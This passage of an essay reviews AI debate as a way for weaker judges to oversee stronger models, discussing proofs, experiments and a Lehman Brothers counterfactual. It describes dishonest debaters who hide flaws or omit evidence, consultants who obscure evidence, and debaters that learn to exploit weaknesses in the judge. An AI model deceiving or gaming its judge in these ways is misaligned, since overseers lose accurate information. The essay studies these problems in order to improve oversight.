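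*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the estimator's errors, including any inconsistency between rounds.

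Suppose the prover offers 20 claims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 95% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator is usually off by only 5 percentage points and the prover earns little. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that it can't locate either.

The proof that honesty pays rests on several assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer all the smaller claims correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion:

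P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

where ε is the largest chance of error in any one of the smaller claims and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then means at most a 4% chance that the majority changes. If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the procedure rejects the claim. The guarantee also applies on average over many questions, so the procedure can fail on a particular one. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.)

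Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler procedure that works on each individual question. Their example is an AI social scientist who says that two thirds of the papers in a field support an assumption, and that a majority is enough to justify it. If there is in fact no majority, at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers do not support the assumption as the AI says they do. An opponent who picks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random therefore catches a false claim with a probability of at least

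(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If one AI argues that 50 of 99 papers support its claim, a single mistake would change the result, and its opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

The opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of catching a lie at each level of the argument. With three levels and ρ = 4, the chance is at least 1/64 per debate, so about 190 debates would be enough for a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure can do much better without further assumptions about how people judge.

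Explanations of historical events are often chains in which every step must hold. For a chain of 20 steps, ρ is 20, and the opponent's chance of 1/20 is no better than picking a step at random. An explanation supported by many separate documents, like the claim about a majority of papers, is easier to test. In both procedures, however, the proof treats the judge's decision on the last small claim as the truth.

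### Early experiments with hidden texts

Many early experiments used questions about a long text that the debaters could read but the judge could read only in part or not at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where consultants caused many of the mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found gains from debate, with language models as the debaters. Recchia and colleagues recount that Khan's team also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested judges who could see all the material, debate helped little or not at all. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the early gains probably came from debaters showing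 judges passages they had not seen. More recent experiments have concentrated on judges who already hold beliefs, or who can see everything they need.

### Judges with strong beliefs

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued for one side in the consultancies and for both sides in the debates. Each session had three rounds, in which the AI systems cited sources and the judges could ask questions. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

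| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The difference between the two procedures among the sceptics was small enough to be due to chance. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

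The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The published figures imply that judges ended up right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right, but in only 37% of those where it was wrong. If judges always behaved this way, a single adviser would have to be right about 70% of the time for consultancy to match debate:

0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 37% = 70%.

Many AI systems answer factual questions correctly more often than that, so consulting one could produce fewer errors overall than a debate. But people would still accept most of its wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, though only with model judges.

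Recchia and colleagues studied an adviser that was usually right. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them question GPT-3.5, which was right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and neither group beat the model's 75%. However, participants who had read both arguments were right more often on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Reading both sides also made people less inclined to follow the model, and their stated probabilities were less accurate (a Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 without the arguments).

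### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the judge could see both the task and the proposed solution. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

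In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In samples of correct verdicts, these judges had worked through the problem themselves in 91 to 100% of debates. In one unsuccessful pair, the share fell from 82% in consultancies to 31% in debates, because the judge mostly summarised what each side had said. The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and later exchanges made no measurable difference.

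This pattern is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. It would also be hard to apply to the Lehman case. Without known answers, an evaluator can't measure whether the critic is better than the judge, and the judge can't run a test to check the critic's claims about the effects of a rescue.

### People, models and panels

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report the largest recent set of experiments. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments and recruited 507 people as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one or both statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks these never existed will probably also be wrong about American policy towards them.

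| Procedure for human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with ordinary debate and with both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but the apparent carry-over to related questions was not. The debate judges began below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it, and 92 people who guessed would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. Debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but it is less clear that it left them more accurate than chance.

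Combining the votes of several judges helped more, and the most accurate method weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence. Confidence was informative, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Letting groups discuss the debate for up to ten minutes afterward did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

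Results for model judges were mixed. When they judged without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and accuracy for the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not too weak to follow them.

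They also assigned true or false beliefs to model judges and put them on panels. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right belief gave up the right answer during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong belief adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Wrong positions were therefore more persuasive on these uniform panels, but the difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for the judges' confidence. On panels of different models the pattern reversed, and lone judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and adopted it 25.8% of the time. Requiring uniform panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three, as one would expect of judges that tend to make the same mistakes.

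### Letting the debaters agree

A debater with an assigned answer has to keep defending it even after the opponent has refuted it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In each round, the two systems identify the crux of their disagreement, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure, compared with 49.2% with ordinary debate.

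The researchers used only questions on which the systems initially disagreed and at least one system was right. They also assumed that both systems were trying to find the truth. When the systems agree on a wrong answer, the judge will nearly always accept it. Two AI systems trained on the same books about 2008 might quickly agree on the usual explanation of the crisis, leaving the judge with no disagreement to examine.

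### The Lehman debate, followed to its last points

None of these experiments used questions about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Their questions had known answers, which let the researchers measure accuracy. Debate has been considered for policy questions, however. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) includes among its examples the question of which of two immigration policies would benefit society more.

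Suppose two AI systems debate whether the recession would have been milder if the authorities had rescued Lehman. The sceptic first argues that the Fed could not legally have lent the money because Lehman lacked adequate collateral. The supporter cites Ball's estimate that Lehman held more than enough assets of the kinds that an existing Fed programme accepted. The sceptic disputes one group of securities in that estimate, and the judge can then look up whether Lehman owned them, how Lehman valued them in its accounts and whether the programme's rules covered them. A debater that has misquoted the accounts will lose this point, even if it writes well.

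The sceptic then accepts that a loan was possible but says it would only have delayed the crisis, since the whole financial system was short of capital. The supporter answers that a delay would have prevented the panic. After a few more exchanges, they narrow the dispute to whether money market funds would have kept lending to companies in October 2008 if Lehman had still been open. Any judge can understand this question, but no document contains the answer and, like the coin in Irving and colleagues' remark, the outcome will never be revealed. The debaters can describe how the funds behaved after the rescue of Bear Stearns in March, but they disagree about whether the funds would have behaved the same way in October.

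The mathematical guarantees don't help here because they assume the judge's decision is correct. If most judges believe that a rescue would have calmed the markets, debaters trained to win will learn to say so, whether or not it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement among the problems that future procedures should address.

Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the question can't be settled. In the Lehman case, a judge could rule that the Fed had enough collateral to lend against but that the effect on the recession remains unknown. But a debater with a losing case could also claim that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators would notice if debaters did this all the time, but might not notice if a debater claimed to know something when it should have admitted ignorance.

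A longer account of what would have followed is harder still to judge. Irving and colleagues note that when a simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose a series of events in which every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. A debater could do this with an account in which a rescued Lehman finds a buyer, Congress acts early and house prices recover. The opponent can reply with an equally plausible series that ends in a deeper crisis. This reply shows that one story proves little, but a dishonest debater can also use it against an honest account.

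### Omitted evidence and better stories

The best argument for using debate on such questions is that an opponent has a reason to bring up what an explanation leaves out. In the earlier example, an invented memo about public anger raised the probability that officials refused the loan for political reasons from 50% to 75%. Suppose the opponent now produces an email from the same weekend in which the Fed's lawyers call the loan illegal. If the chance of finding such an email is 0.1 under the political account and 0.4 under the legal one, the odds fall from 3 to

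3 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.75,

which is a probability of 43%. A single AI system arguing for the political account could have left out the email without saying anything false. Michael and colleagues' finding about consultants who obscured evidence suggests that this danger is real. Debate offers less protection if both debaters are copies of one model, since neither may know that the email exists. Nor does it help if both debaters give the wrong cause, because the judge can only choose between them.

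The argument against debate is that when the evidence runs out, the judge still has to pick a winner, and the better storyteller then has an advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges pick the true side in 90% of debates that end on a point they can check. Where the last point can't be checked and the false side tells the better story, they do so in only 35%. If 80% of debates end on a point they can check, overall accuracy is

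0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 35% = 79%.

If only 20% do, it is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 35% = 46%,

which is worse than tossing a coin. A debater that is losing on the documents also has a reason to steer the argument towards what the markets would have done. Training could teach it to do this. Carro and colleagues mention an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

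Evaluators can limit this tactic by making each debater commit to its argument before the first round. Each would list the steps by which a rescue would have changed the recession, or failed to, and the documents that bear on each step. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the judge did much better when the liar had to commit to one story. The judge could also give a separate verdict on each step, with "cannot be known" as an option, so that a debater who was right about the collateral would not automatically win the argument about the recession.

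Researchers could measure how much less accurate a judge is when the final point in a debate can't be checked. Two AI systems would debate why an empire in a simulated game collapsed, and the researchers would find the true cause by rerunning the game. The judge could look up a record that settles the final disagreement in only half of the debates. The judge's accuracy without the record would better indicate how far to trust a verdict on why Lehman Brothers collapsed.
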